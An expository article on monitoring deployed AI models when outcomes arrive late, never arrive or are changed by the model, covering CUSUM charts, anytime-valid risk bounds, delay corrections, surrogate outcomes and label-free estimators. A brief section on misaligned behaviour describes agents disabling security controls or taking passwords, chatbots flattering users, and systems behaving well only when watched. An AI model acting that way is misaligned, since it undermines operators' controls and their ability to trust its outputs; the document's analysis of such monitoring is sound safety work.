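# Monitoring deployed AI when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the AI itself

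## What a monitor needs, and how ground truth fails

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring whether it still works as it should. Hospitals monitor models that score patients for risk, banks monitor models that score loan applicants, and AI companies monitor chatbots that answer questions from millions of people. Tests before release are not enough, because patients, borrowers and questions change, and so do the software and institutions around the model. An AI system can also stay online and return well-formed answers while those answers get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources.

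The most direct way to check a deployed AI system is to compare its outputs with what turned out to be true. For example, if a model predicted that a patient would return to hospital, the check is whether the patient did. In many deployments, the outcome becomes known only months later, is never recorded, exists only for some cases, or changes because of the system's output. Statisticians, drug regulators and machine-learning researchers have developed partial substitutes for this comparison, each with its own assumptions.

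### The basic loop

Ground truth is what actually happened, or what the correct answer was. A label is the recorded version of the ground truth for one case, such as "repaid", "malignant" or "back in hospital on day 12". The reference standard is the procedure that produces labels, such as a biopsy, an expert's review, a check of hospital admission records or a user's rating.

When labels are available, monitoring is a simple loop. The operator logs each output and scores it as right or wrong when its label arrives. The scores from a week or a month give an error rate, or a rate of harm. The monitor compares that rate with a baseline, often the rate from testing before release, and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a tolerance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write this as a hypothesis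 test. Let *M*₀ be the model's performance before deployment, *M*₁ its performance afterwards, and τ the largest drop that the operator will tolerate. The default hypothesis is *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ, and the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence against it is strong enough.

A monitor's false alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm when nothing harmful has changed. Its detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a harmful change and the alarm. An operator can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms, but improving both usually requires more or better labels. Dolin and colleagues want clinical monitors to come with explicit guarantees on error rates. But they cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after release.

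*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared scores with outcomes for a model that scores more than five million US veterans a year for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. It matched the scores from each December with outcomes from the following March. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288 people. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

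Even with complete labels, a result like this needs interpretation. The model always flagged the top tenth of cases, while the prevalence of the outcome (the share of all cases in which it occurs) fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In the first year the model caught about 48% of the veterans who later went into hospital or died. If it had caught the same share in the last year, the rarer outcome alone would have lowered the proportion of flagged veterans who had the outcome from 18.3% to about 14.4%. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from the outcome becoming rarer. The flags became less reliable for the staff who used them, but the model was not missing a much larger share of the people at risk.

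### Input shift and concept shift

Input shift, usually called covariate shift in the technical literature, is a change in the kinds of cases a system receives, P(*X*), while the relation between cases and outcomes, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from elderly patients and is then used on younger ones. Concept shift, usually called concept drift, is a change in P(*Y* | *X*) while P(*X*) stays the same. The paper's example is a new clinical guideline under which a patient with identical measurements gets a different diagnosis. A change in prevalence, such as an outbreak of disease, is called label shift.

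An operator can look for input shift without labels by comparing this month's cases with last year's. Pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so this comparison can't reveal it. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested both kinds of shift on a public fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions, injecting artificial changes and withholding the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A monitor built from label-free indicators detected the input shift in every test window but never detected the concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. The perfect result on input shift is weak evidence about subtler, natural shifts, since Solozobov chose the changes. The failure on concept shift is more general, because no test on the inputs alone can distinguish two periods whose inputs follow the same distribution. Fraudsters take advantage of this by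 changing their methods while keeping their transactions statistically ordinary.

A change in inputs can set off an alarm without causing harm. The younger patients in the example, for instance, might be easier to diagnose. Most monitors still track inputs and outputs because those are the data operators have. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor concept shift.

### How labels go missing

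Naveed and colleagues write that production labels can be "delayed, missing, selectively observed, or changed by corrective action". A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

Label delay is the time between a model's output and its label, the actual outcome used to check that output. A bank that makes a three-year loan cannot know in the first month whether the borrower will repay. If its credit model goes wrong in January, the defaults that would reveal the problem may not begin until the bank has made many more loans using the same faulty scores. Solozobov calls this delay the blind period. It runs from days or weeks in card fraud, where banks wait for customers to notice strange charges, to months or years in clinical prediction.

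Some cases never get a label, however long the company waits. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together. The person falls ill, blames something else and never contacts the company. In the company's logs, the conversation looks just like one that went well. Voluntary incident reports recover some of these cases, but they seldom include a count of the uses that caused no trouble.

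Other labels, called selective labels by statisticians, exist only for cases that received a certain decision. For example, a clinic might use a model to read scans for signs of cancer, and its doctors might take biopsies only from the patients the model flags. If 50 flagged patients have biopsies and 40 turn out to have cancer, the clinic knows that 10 flags were wrong, but not how many cancers the model missed. The biopsy results would be the same whether the model missed no cancers or another 40.

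The system can also change the outcome it predicted, which researchers call performativity. If it warns ward staff that a patient is likely to have a cardiac arrest, they may treat the patient and prevent it. The record then shows a warning and no arrest, just as it would for a false positive, so the model appears worse when staff respond well. The label is on time and accurate, but the monitor lacks the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened without the warning.

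Some labels arrive but are wrong. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model from 40,971 discharges at a hospital in Taiwan to predict which patients would return within 30 days. An audit of the raw data showed that their first figure for the readmission rate, 9.7%, covered only days 15 to 30. The corrected rate was 20.8%. The records also showed that 128 patients had died within 30 days of discharge without being readmitted, and the label grouped them with the patients who stayed well. The data also could not separate planned returns from unplanned ones. When Po and colleagues removed the stays marked as planned and refitted the model, its score for ranking patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.816 to 0.726, because part of the original score came from identifying patients who were already scheduled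 to return.

Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 report unavailable ground truth as a problem and eight address part of it, mostly by using proxies for the missing labels. How far to trust these proxies is still an open question, as is how to monitor a model after retraining or another intervention has changed the data. Evidence for monitoring tools in general is limited. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine of the sources report a test in live production.

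### Two running examples

A hospital model much like the one in Taiwan can illustrate these problems. At discharge it estimates each patient's chance of returning within 30 days, and nurses telephone the patients with high scores. (In Taiwan the clinicians never saw the scores, so the model could not affect care.) A patient can be labelled as not readmitted only after the 30 days have passed. In *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*, Shao, Shu and colleagues (2026) had to drop the last month of discharges from a Shanghai hospital, 3,109 in all, because follow-up was incomplete. Some labels stay wrong permanently because a hospital's own records show only readmissions to that hospital. *Data-driven insights into interhospital care fragmentation*, a study of more than 960,000 readmissions among people aged 65 and over, found that 36% were to a different hospital.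 And if the nurses' calls work, they prevent some of the readmissions that the model predicted.

The other example is a general-purpose chatbot. People ask it to fix code, draft letters, explain a lease or say whether a rash needs a doctor, and no single outcome covers all of these uses. Code that fails to run supplies a label within seconds, but bad advice about a lease may come to light years later, in a dispute the operator never hears about. The operator has the conversation logs and an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records a practitioner's warning that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The report also notes that evaluators often have no reliable reference for deciding whether a chatbot's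 answer was correct.

### Degraded and misaligned behaviour

Degraded behaviour means that the system does its task worse than before. The task hasn't changed, so the same standard still applies. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which the language model GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. The examination has an answer key, so anyone can check whether the new answers were worse.

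Misaligned behaviour means the system pursues something its developers or users did not want. For example, a chatbot might flatter people instead of correcting them, or an agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools as well as producing text) might switch off a security control to finish a job faster. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines part of this behaviour as "significant uninstructed actions" by agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The flattering chatbot falls outside this definition because it need not breach any control.

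Readmission has a natural outcome variable because an admissions desk records each arrival for reasons unrelated to the model, but misaligned behaviour often has no such record. Naveed and colleagues observe that an agent can reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action. If an agent copies a password it did not need and then completes the task, the operator's measure of success counts the run as a success. To label the run correctly, someone has to read the log of the agent's steps and decide what the operator had authorised, which is a judgement about permission and purpose. Someone therefore has to create a reference standard before anyone can collect labels.

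User ratings may even be higher for worse answers, because people can enjoy flattery. An error count doesn't show whether a system gave a wrong answer because it could not do better or because it did not try. Inspection can also fail, because a system might behave well only when it detects that someone is watching. Rao and colleagues list the detection of such deceptive behaviour as an obstacle to security monitoring.

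### What NIST found unresolved

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) is the broadest official survey of these difficulties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

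The report covers missing ground truth under functionality. Participants complained of a lack of good reference data and asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger action. One asked what happens to drift monitoring when monitoring and intervention follow each other closely, which is another form of the ward-warning problem. The report covers feedback under human factors, where it finds too little research on how users and AI systems change each other over time. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The report leaves open how often to monitor, how to reduce the burden on users and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

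NIST AI 800-4 documents what practitioners find difficult. It does not test any method or measure how often each problem occurs, and its workshop quotations are unattributed and taken from notes. NIST held another workshop in May 2026, on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work.

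## Outcomes that arrive late

When labels arrive late, an operator can compare a model's outputs with what happened only for older cases. A good statistical method raises an alarm soon after the labels arrive, or extracts some information from cases whose outcomes are still unknown, but no method removes the wait for newer labels.

### Why repeated tests need a control limit

Sequential monitoring is a hypothesis test that the operator updates as labels come in. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts for a similar readmission model. The null hypothesis describes acceptable behaviour, such as an error rate of no more than 10%. The chart statistic summarises the evidence against the null hypothesis so far. The control limit is the value at which the statistic triggers an alarm. People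 then investigate the cause, which could be a change in the patients, a broken data feed or the model itself.

An operator who repeats an ordinary significance test every month becomes more likely to get a false alarm. A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. Over 12 monthly tests on separate batches of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If each test uses all the data so far, the chance rises more slowly because the tests overlap, but it still rises. Drug regulators have the same problem when they check accumulating safety data.

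Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the effect with simulated streams of yes-or-no outcomes. They calculated a standard lower bound on the average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, at up to 100 points as each stream grew from 20 to 1,000 outcomes. At any single point the bound was wrong about as often as intended, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the permitted error among the checks, known as a Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any error in a stream to at most 10%. However, the correction ignores the overlap between checks, which makes each one stricter than necessary, so real changes take longer to detect.

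### CUSUM charts

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would look unremarkable on any one day. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Its one-sided form is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0.

Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors among the labels that arrive on day *t*, and the reference value *k* lies between the acceptable and unacceptable numbers of errors. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches the control limit.

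Suppose the hospital discharges 100 patients a day, and the model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. The reference value is 12.5%, or 12.5 errors a day, and the control limit is 10. Before the change, the model makes about 10 errors a day, so the statistic tends to fall by 2.5 a day until it reaches zero. It can't go below zero, so months of good performance don't build up a negative total that would hide a later decline.

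For 30 days after the change, the incoming labels are still for patients scored before it. Once labels from the new period arrive, the statistic climbs by about 2.5 a day and reaches 10 after about four days. The alarm comes around day 34, after the model has scored about 3,400 patients at the worse error rate and made about 170 more errors than it would have at the old rate. With immediate labels, the same chart would raise the alarm around day 4, after about 400 patients.

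Since most of the delay comes from the labels, the hospital can use a strict control limit without adding much to it. If errors are independent, a limit of 10 produces a false alarm roughly once every couple of years. Doubling it to 20 would make false alarms about a hundred times rarer and add only four days to the 34 days.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an extreme case. A monitor tracked the precision of a mental-health classifier (the share of its positive predictions that were right). The alarm came shortly after performance began to fall when labels were instant, but never came during the simulation when labels were a month late. The simulation ran for only 20 steps and the delay was 18, so this result was almost inevitable, but a short pilot of a real system would have the same problem.

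Operators usually describe a control limit by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. This number should be high while the system works and low after it fails. In *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, the target was one false alarm per 400 normal cases. In some of the simulations, charts that ignored known differences in risk between cases gave a false alarm about every 270 cases. A hospital that receives sicker patients in winter would have a similar problem if its chart assumed a constant error rate.

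The chart can also update after every case, using weights from a likelihood ratio. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives a version for surgical outcomes in which each bad outcome adds log(θ₁/θ₀) and each good one adds log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the acceptable rate and θ₁ the unacceptable one. If the acceptable error rate is 10% and the unacceptable rate is 15%, an error adds about 0.41 and a correct prediction subtracts about 0.06. These changes cancel out on average at an error rate of 12.4%, close to the reference value in the example.

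### Using bad outcomes as they happen

The example assumed that the hospital learns nothing about a patient until day 30, but if a patient returns on day 3, the hospital knows the outcome that day.

*CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of early information to monitor hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals. Its chart compares the number of implants that have failed with the number expected, given how long each patient has had the implant. The chart rises when an implant fails and falls gradually otherwise. The researchers set the control limit by simulation, so that a hospital with normal results had a 5% chance of a false alarm over six years.

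They then looked at the hospitals that the national implant register's yearly comparison would have flagged in the first three years. Among those that both kinds of chart detected, the new chart raised the alarm a median of nine months earlier than a monthly CUSUM that waited a full year for each patient, and an older chart that also used failures as they happened raised it seven months earlier. Both faster charts missed two of the hospitals and flagged one or two that the yearly comparison had not. Nobody knew which hospitals had a problem, so the data can show which method was faster but not which was more accurate.

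When a model predicts readmission within 30 days, the errors that surface in the first few days are all misses, meaning patients with low scores who came back. A false alarm can't be confirmed before day 30, because until then a patient with a high score could still be readmitted. The monitor therefore has to compare early misses with the number normally seen by that day, and leave false alarms until day 30. It also needs a separate adjustment if staff treat patients differently because of their scores.

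### Anytime-valid bounds and supervised risk monitoring

A CUSUM chart works best when the operator knows roughly what the change will look like. Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted a monitor that made almost no assumptions about the change and ignored harmless shifts. Later researchers call the resulting method supervised risk monitoring, because it uses true labels. "Risk" means the expected loss per case. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

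The method uses an anytime-valid lower bound, meaning one that remains valid however often the operator checks it. One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new label, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were, say, 10%. At fair odds, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the operator can reject an error rate of 10% with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The lower bound is the smallest error rate not yet rejected. For data that drift over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related bound that does not require a constant error rate.

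The monitor follows these steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper bound *U*₀ on the model's initial risk from a labelled test set.
2. Choose a tolerance ε for increases in risk.
3. As labels arrive, singly or in delayed batches, update an anytime-valid lower bound *L*ₜ on the running risk, which is the average risk over all cases since release.
4. Raise an alarm when *L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε.

If the running risk never exceeds the initial risk by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, a value the operator chooses. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided that the loss has a fixed maximum and the labelled cases are independent, but it sets no limit on detection delay. The size of the initial test set also affects how far the risk must rise to trigger an alarm. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage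 points on the initial risk, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the running risk would have to exceed the originally measured error rate by about 7.5 points.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some images, drew zigzag lines over others and moved the digits in a third set. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently harmed the model, although it looks the least serious to a person. A monitor that compared only the inputs could have raised an alarm for all three changes.

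Averaging over all past time makes the method slow to detect a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points. After *m* more cases, the running average is 10% + 10% × *m*/(10,000 + *m*), which reaches 15% only when *m* is 10,000. A model that has worked well for a year could therefore perform badly for another year before the average passes 15%. If the error rate had risen to exactly 15%, the average would never reach that threshold.

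Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measured the delay before an alarm on a small language model that answered a stream of questions, with one true label per step. From step 200 they used questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The running average of the risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the supervised monitor raised its alarm at about step 530. Averaging therefore delayed the alarm by about 80 steps and statistical uncertainty by another 250, even with a permitted false alarm rate of 25%. Their method, which adds machine-made labels to the true ones, needed about 500 steps.

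One remedy is to start a new test with every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm, which is only 20 cases if δ is 5%. To guarantee an average of 10,000 cases, the operator would have to set δ at 0.01%, and each test would need more evidence to raise an alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, build bounds backwards from the newest case and check whether they conflict with bounds built forwards from the start. The expected delay in detecting an increase in risk is shorter when the increase is larger.

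### Correcting for harms that have not surfaced yet

Recent cases nearly always look safer than they are, because some of their harms have not surfaced. Operators can correct for this if they know the usual pattern of delay. If 40% of harms surface within 30 days, and 2% of the cases that are now 30 days old have led to a recorded harm, the eventual rate is about 2% ÷ 0.4 = 5%. In general,

eventual rate = observed rate at age *a* ÷ *F*(*a*),

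where *F*(*a*) is the share of eventual harms that surface by age *a*.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. If the 2% came from 20 harms among 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for the eventual rate would run from about 3% to 8%.

This estimate also depends on a stable delay pattern. If people start reporting faster, so that 60% of harms surface within 30 days, the same 2% implies an eventual rate of 3.3%. If reporting slows and the share falls to 20%, it implies 10%. We can't distinguish these cases from the early labels. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about purchases that follow an advertisement, where a low early rate could mean few buyers or slow ones.

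Rapid growth in users can distort the estimate of *F*. Suppose half of all harms surface in the month of use and half in the following month, while the number of users doubles every month. Two thirds of the harms that surface this month will then come from this month's users, because there are twice as many of them as last month's. An operator who took *F* to be two thirds instead of one half would underestimate the eventual harm rate by a quarter. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each earlier group of users by the number of purchases expected from it.

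### Delayed-feedback models from advertising and fraud detection

Advertising companies met this problem early because they retrain their models constantly. Their models predict conversions, which are purchases or other actions that follow an advertisement. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that 58.7% of conversions in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, and the rest over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete labels would leave the model out of date, but treating every recent click without a conversion as a failure would bias it. The first-day share also depends on the length of the follow-up period. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) follows Criteo conversions for at most 12 days and finds that a large majority came on the first day.

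Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, combined a model of whether a user will ever convert with a second model of how long conversion takes. Together they show how far to trust the absence of a conversion. If the chance of an eventual conversion is *p*, the chance that a user who has not converted by age *a* will still do so is

*p*(1 − *F*(*a*)) ÷ (1 − *p* *F*(*a*)).

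The same formula applies to harms. With *p* at 5% and *F* at 40%, a case with no recorded harm after 30 days still has about a 3.1% chance that one will appear later, so it can be counted as about 3.1% of a failure and 96.9% of a success. Chapelle's model assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, but real delays often have daily or weekly cycles, and later models dropped the assumption.

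Recent work mostly makes these models faster or more detailed. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, 2025) estimates how each late conversion would have changed the model, and adjusts the model without fully retraining it. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) handles both the delay before a purchase and the further delay before a possible refund. TWICE learns purchase rates from recent clicks, and delays from purchases as they arrive. In a live trial on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, it increased revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. These results show better predictions, but the trial did not test whether the method would detect a failing model. The method also uses the model's own predicted conversion rates to correct for delay. A monitor would need conversion rates from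 an independent source, or a fault in the model could distort the check on it.

Card fraud is the other early setting. Banks get quick labels for the few transactions their investigators check, and slow ones for the rest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues showed in 2015 that training a separate model on each kind of label and combining their outputs worked better than pooling the labels. Solozobov describes a later system, PRODEM, which uses data the bank already has to predict each month whether a fraud model is getting worse.

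Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, apply partial counting directly to evaluation. Suppose a fraud model approves a transaction and gives it a 3% chance of being fraudulent. Their method counts the transaction as 0.03 of a missed fraud and 0.97 of a correct approval until the true label arrives and replaces the estimate. If the delay has nothing to do with the outcome, the labels that have already arrived accurately measure the model's past performance, and the partial counts bring that measurement up to date.

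The error in the partial counts depends on how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and a new kind of fraud can disrupt that match. In tests on simulated data and four real datasets, the correction recovered the model's recall (the share of actual positives it caught) in some of the real settings. It only partly corrected other measures, including precision.

### Surrogate outcomes

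A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later one. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could also track how well the model predicts 5-day survival. A drop in 5-day performance would act as a "canary", or early warning. In the readmission example, the surrogate could be a return within seven days, which would cut the label delay from 30 days to seven.

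Medical researchers have studied when such a substitution is safe, usually for deciding whether a drug works. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criterion in 1989. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The second condition is written P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*), where *Y* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *T* the treatment. It means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. For a monitor, the "treatment" could be a new version of the model or a change in how staff use it.

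A single early measurement rarely captures a whole effect. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a surrogate index. They use older data that includes both early and late outcomes to learn how to predict the late outcome from the early ones. They then predict the late outcome for people in a new experiment and compare the predictions for the treated and untreated groups. In a test on a Californian job-training programme, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect over nine years. The method still requires that the early outcomes together capture the whole effect, and that the relation between early and late outcomes is the same in the old and new data. Concept shift can violate the second condition.

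When these conditions fail, a treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors once prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths.

The same could happen with readmissions. Suppose the hospital moves all its follow-up calls into the first week after discharge. Returns within seven days fall from 5% to 4%, but returns within 30 days rise from 20% to 21%, because nobody calls later. A monitor that tracked only first-week returns would show an improvement. Prentice's criterion fails because, among patients who didn't return in the first week, the chance of a later return has risen from 15.8% to 17.7%.

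Feng and colleagues argue that surrogates for monitoring need not meet the formal standards of drug trials, because a false alarm does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment. That is a good reason to investigate when a surrogate gets worse, but a much weaker reason to be reassured when it holds steady, because a failure it misses can do as much harm as it would without any monitor.

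### What to recheck when the late outcomes come in

Corrections and surrogates produce forecasts, and late outcomes are the only direct test of them. An operator can prepare for that test by grouping cases by the date of the model's output and saving each estimate when it is made. Suppose the January group had a 2% harm rate after 30 days and the operator forecast a final rate of 5%. If the final rate is 6%, only a third of the harms surfaced within 30 days, not the 40% that the forecast implied. The operator should then check whether harms in later groups are surfacing just as slowly. If they are, a 2% rate after 30 days in those groups would also suggest a final rate of about 6%.

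The hospital should check its surrogate in a similar way, by comparing 30-day return rates among patients with the same seven-day result before and after any change to the model or to care. If the rates differ, as they did after the hospital moved its calls, the surrogate is no longer a valid substitute for the outcome, even if it still predicts which patients will return. The hospital should also rerun the monitor on the completed labels to find out whether it missed a decline and whether past alarms were justified.

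Labels that seemed final can also change, such as when a customer returns a purchase or a bank reverses a fraud claim. The anytime-valid guarantee covers repeated checks as labels accumulate, but not later changes to those labels. The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to enter each case once, after its full follow-up period, and to run a separate, faster monitor on provisional labels with its own allowance for false alarms.

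## Estimating performance with no labels

An operator without recent labels still has the model's inputs and outputs, and usually some older cases with known outcomes. Label-free methods use these to estimate whether the model has got worse. Some work well when failures come from unfamiliar inputs, but a simple proof shows that none can detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs unchanged.

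### Comparing inputs

A drift test compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of inputs from a period when the model worked well, and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain. Dolin and colleagues list several such tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one variable at a time, such as age, while maximum mean discrepancy compares many variables at once. Operators can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. Guan and colleagues describe the same comparison for a model's outputs, such as its average confidence.

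A drift test used as a performance alarm can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Suppose a hospital network compares two months with 100,000 patients each and finds that the average age has risen by 0.2 years. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the rise is about three times its standard error, so the test raises an alarm, even though such a small change would hardly affect the model's performance. With few patients and hundreds of variables, the test may miss a change that does affect performance.

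Importance weighting estimates how a change in inputs affects a model's performance. If a model's error rate was 10% for patients under 70 and 20% for older ones, and the share of older patients has risen from 50% to 80%, the estimated error rate rises from 15% to 18%. The operator can set an alarm on that estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that P(*Y* | *X*), the relation between inputs and outcomes, has not changed. Here, that means the error rate within each age group is the same as before. The method also needs labelled examples of every kind of case that now occurs. If the labelled data include no children, weighting cannot show how the model performs on them.

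### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities were right, a model's average confidence would equal its accuracy, so accuracy could be measured without labels. But models are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 labelled test cases correctly. ATC finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of the cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 820 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%. An operator could raise an alarm when this estimate falls below a chosen level.

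ATC was much more accurate than average confidence in tests on images and text. After the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities on familiar data, ATC's estimates for new versions of the ImageNet photograph collection were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did worse when the photographs showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, such as new kinds of animal within a broader group. Its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four such datasets. An operator could not rely on estimates with errors this large to detect a five-point drop in accuracy.

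### Disagreement and D3M

A third family of methods compares the answers of several models that all fit the training data. If the models agree on familiar cases but disagree on new ones, the training data did not determine the right answers for the new cases, and the deployed model may be wrong on them.

The simplest version is to train two models with different random starting points and use their disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate. However, the two models can make the same mistake, which the disagreement rate misses. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by 17.9 points on a set of Amazon reviews, while ATC was off by 1.6.

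Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a more elaborate version called D3M. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The researchers train a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each case, this layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model gives the answer with the highest average probability.
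2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on, and use the last layer to generate 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set, they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the deployed model, and they record the highest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
3. **Deploy.** They calculate the maximum disagreement rate in the same way for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. D3M raises an alarm if the result reaches a high quantile of the recorded rates, such as the 90th percentile.

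If nothing has changed, an alarm threshold at the 90th percentile gives a false alarm rate of about 10% per batch. A hospital that checked one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year. D3M doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the new data were known to harm the model's performance. The datasets were heart-disease records from different hospitals, newly collected photographs of familiar objects (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data (Camelyon17). The table gives the true positive rate (the share of harmful batches that set off an alarm) for batches of 10 and 50 cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that trains new models on each batch. The deep ensemble compares the uncertainty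 of several separately trained networks, and the last row shows the test that trains a classifier to tell old cases from new.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 cases | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 cases | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |

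In batches of 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of harmful batches in all three datasets. But its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50 heart patients. The researchers also counted only runs whose false positive rate on familiar data was below 10%, and chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shift. An operator can also discard runs with too many false positives, but can't choose settings using a shift that hasn't happened yet.

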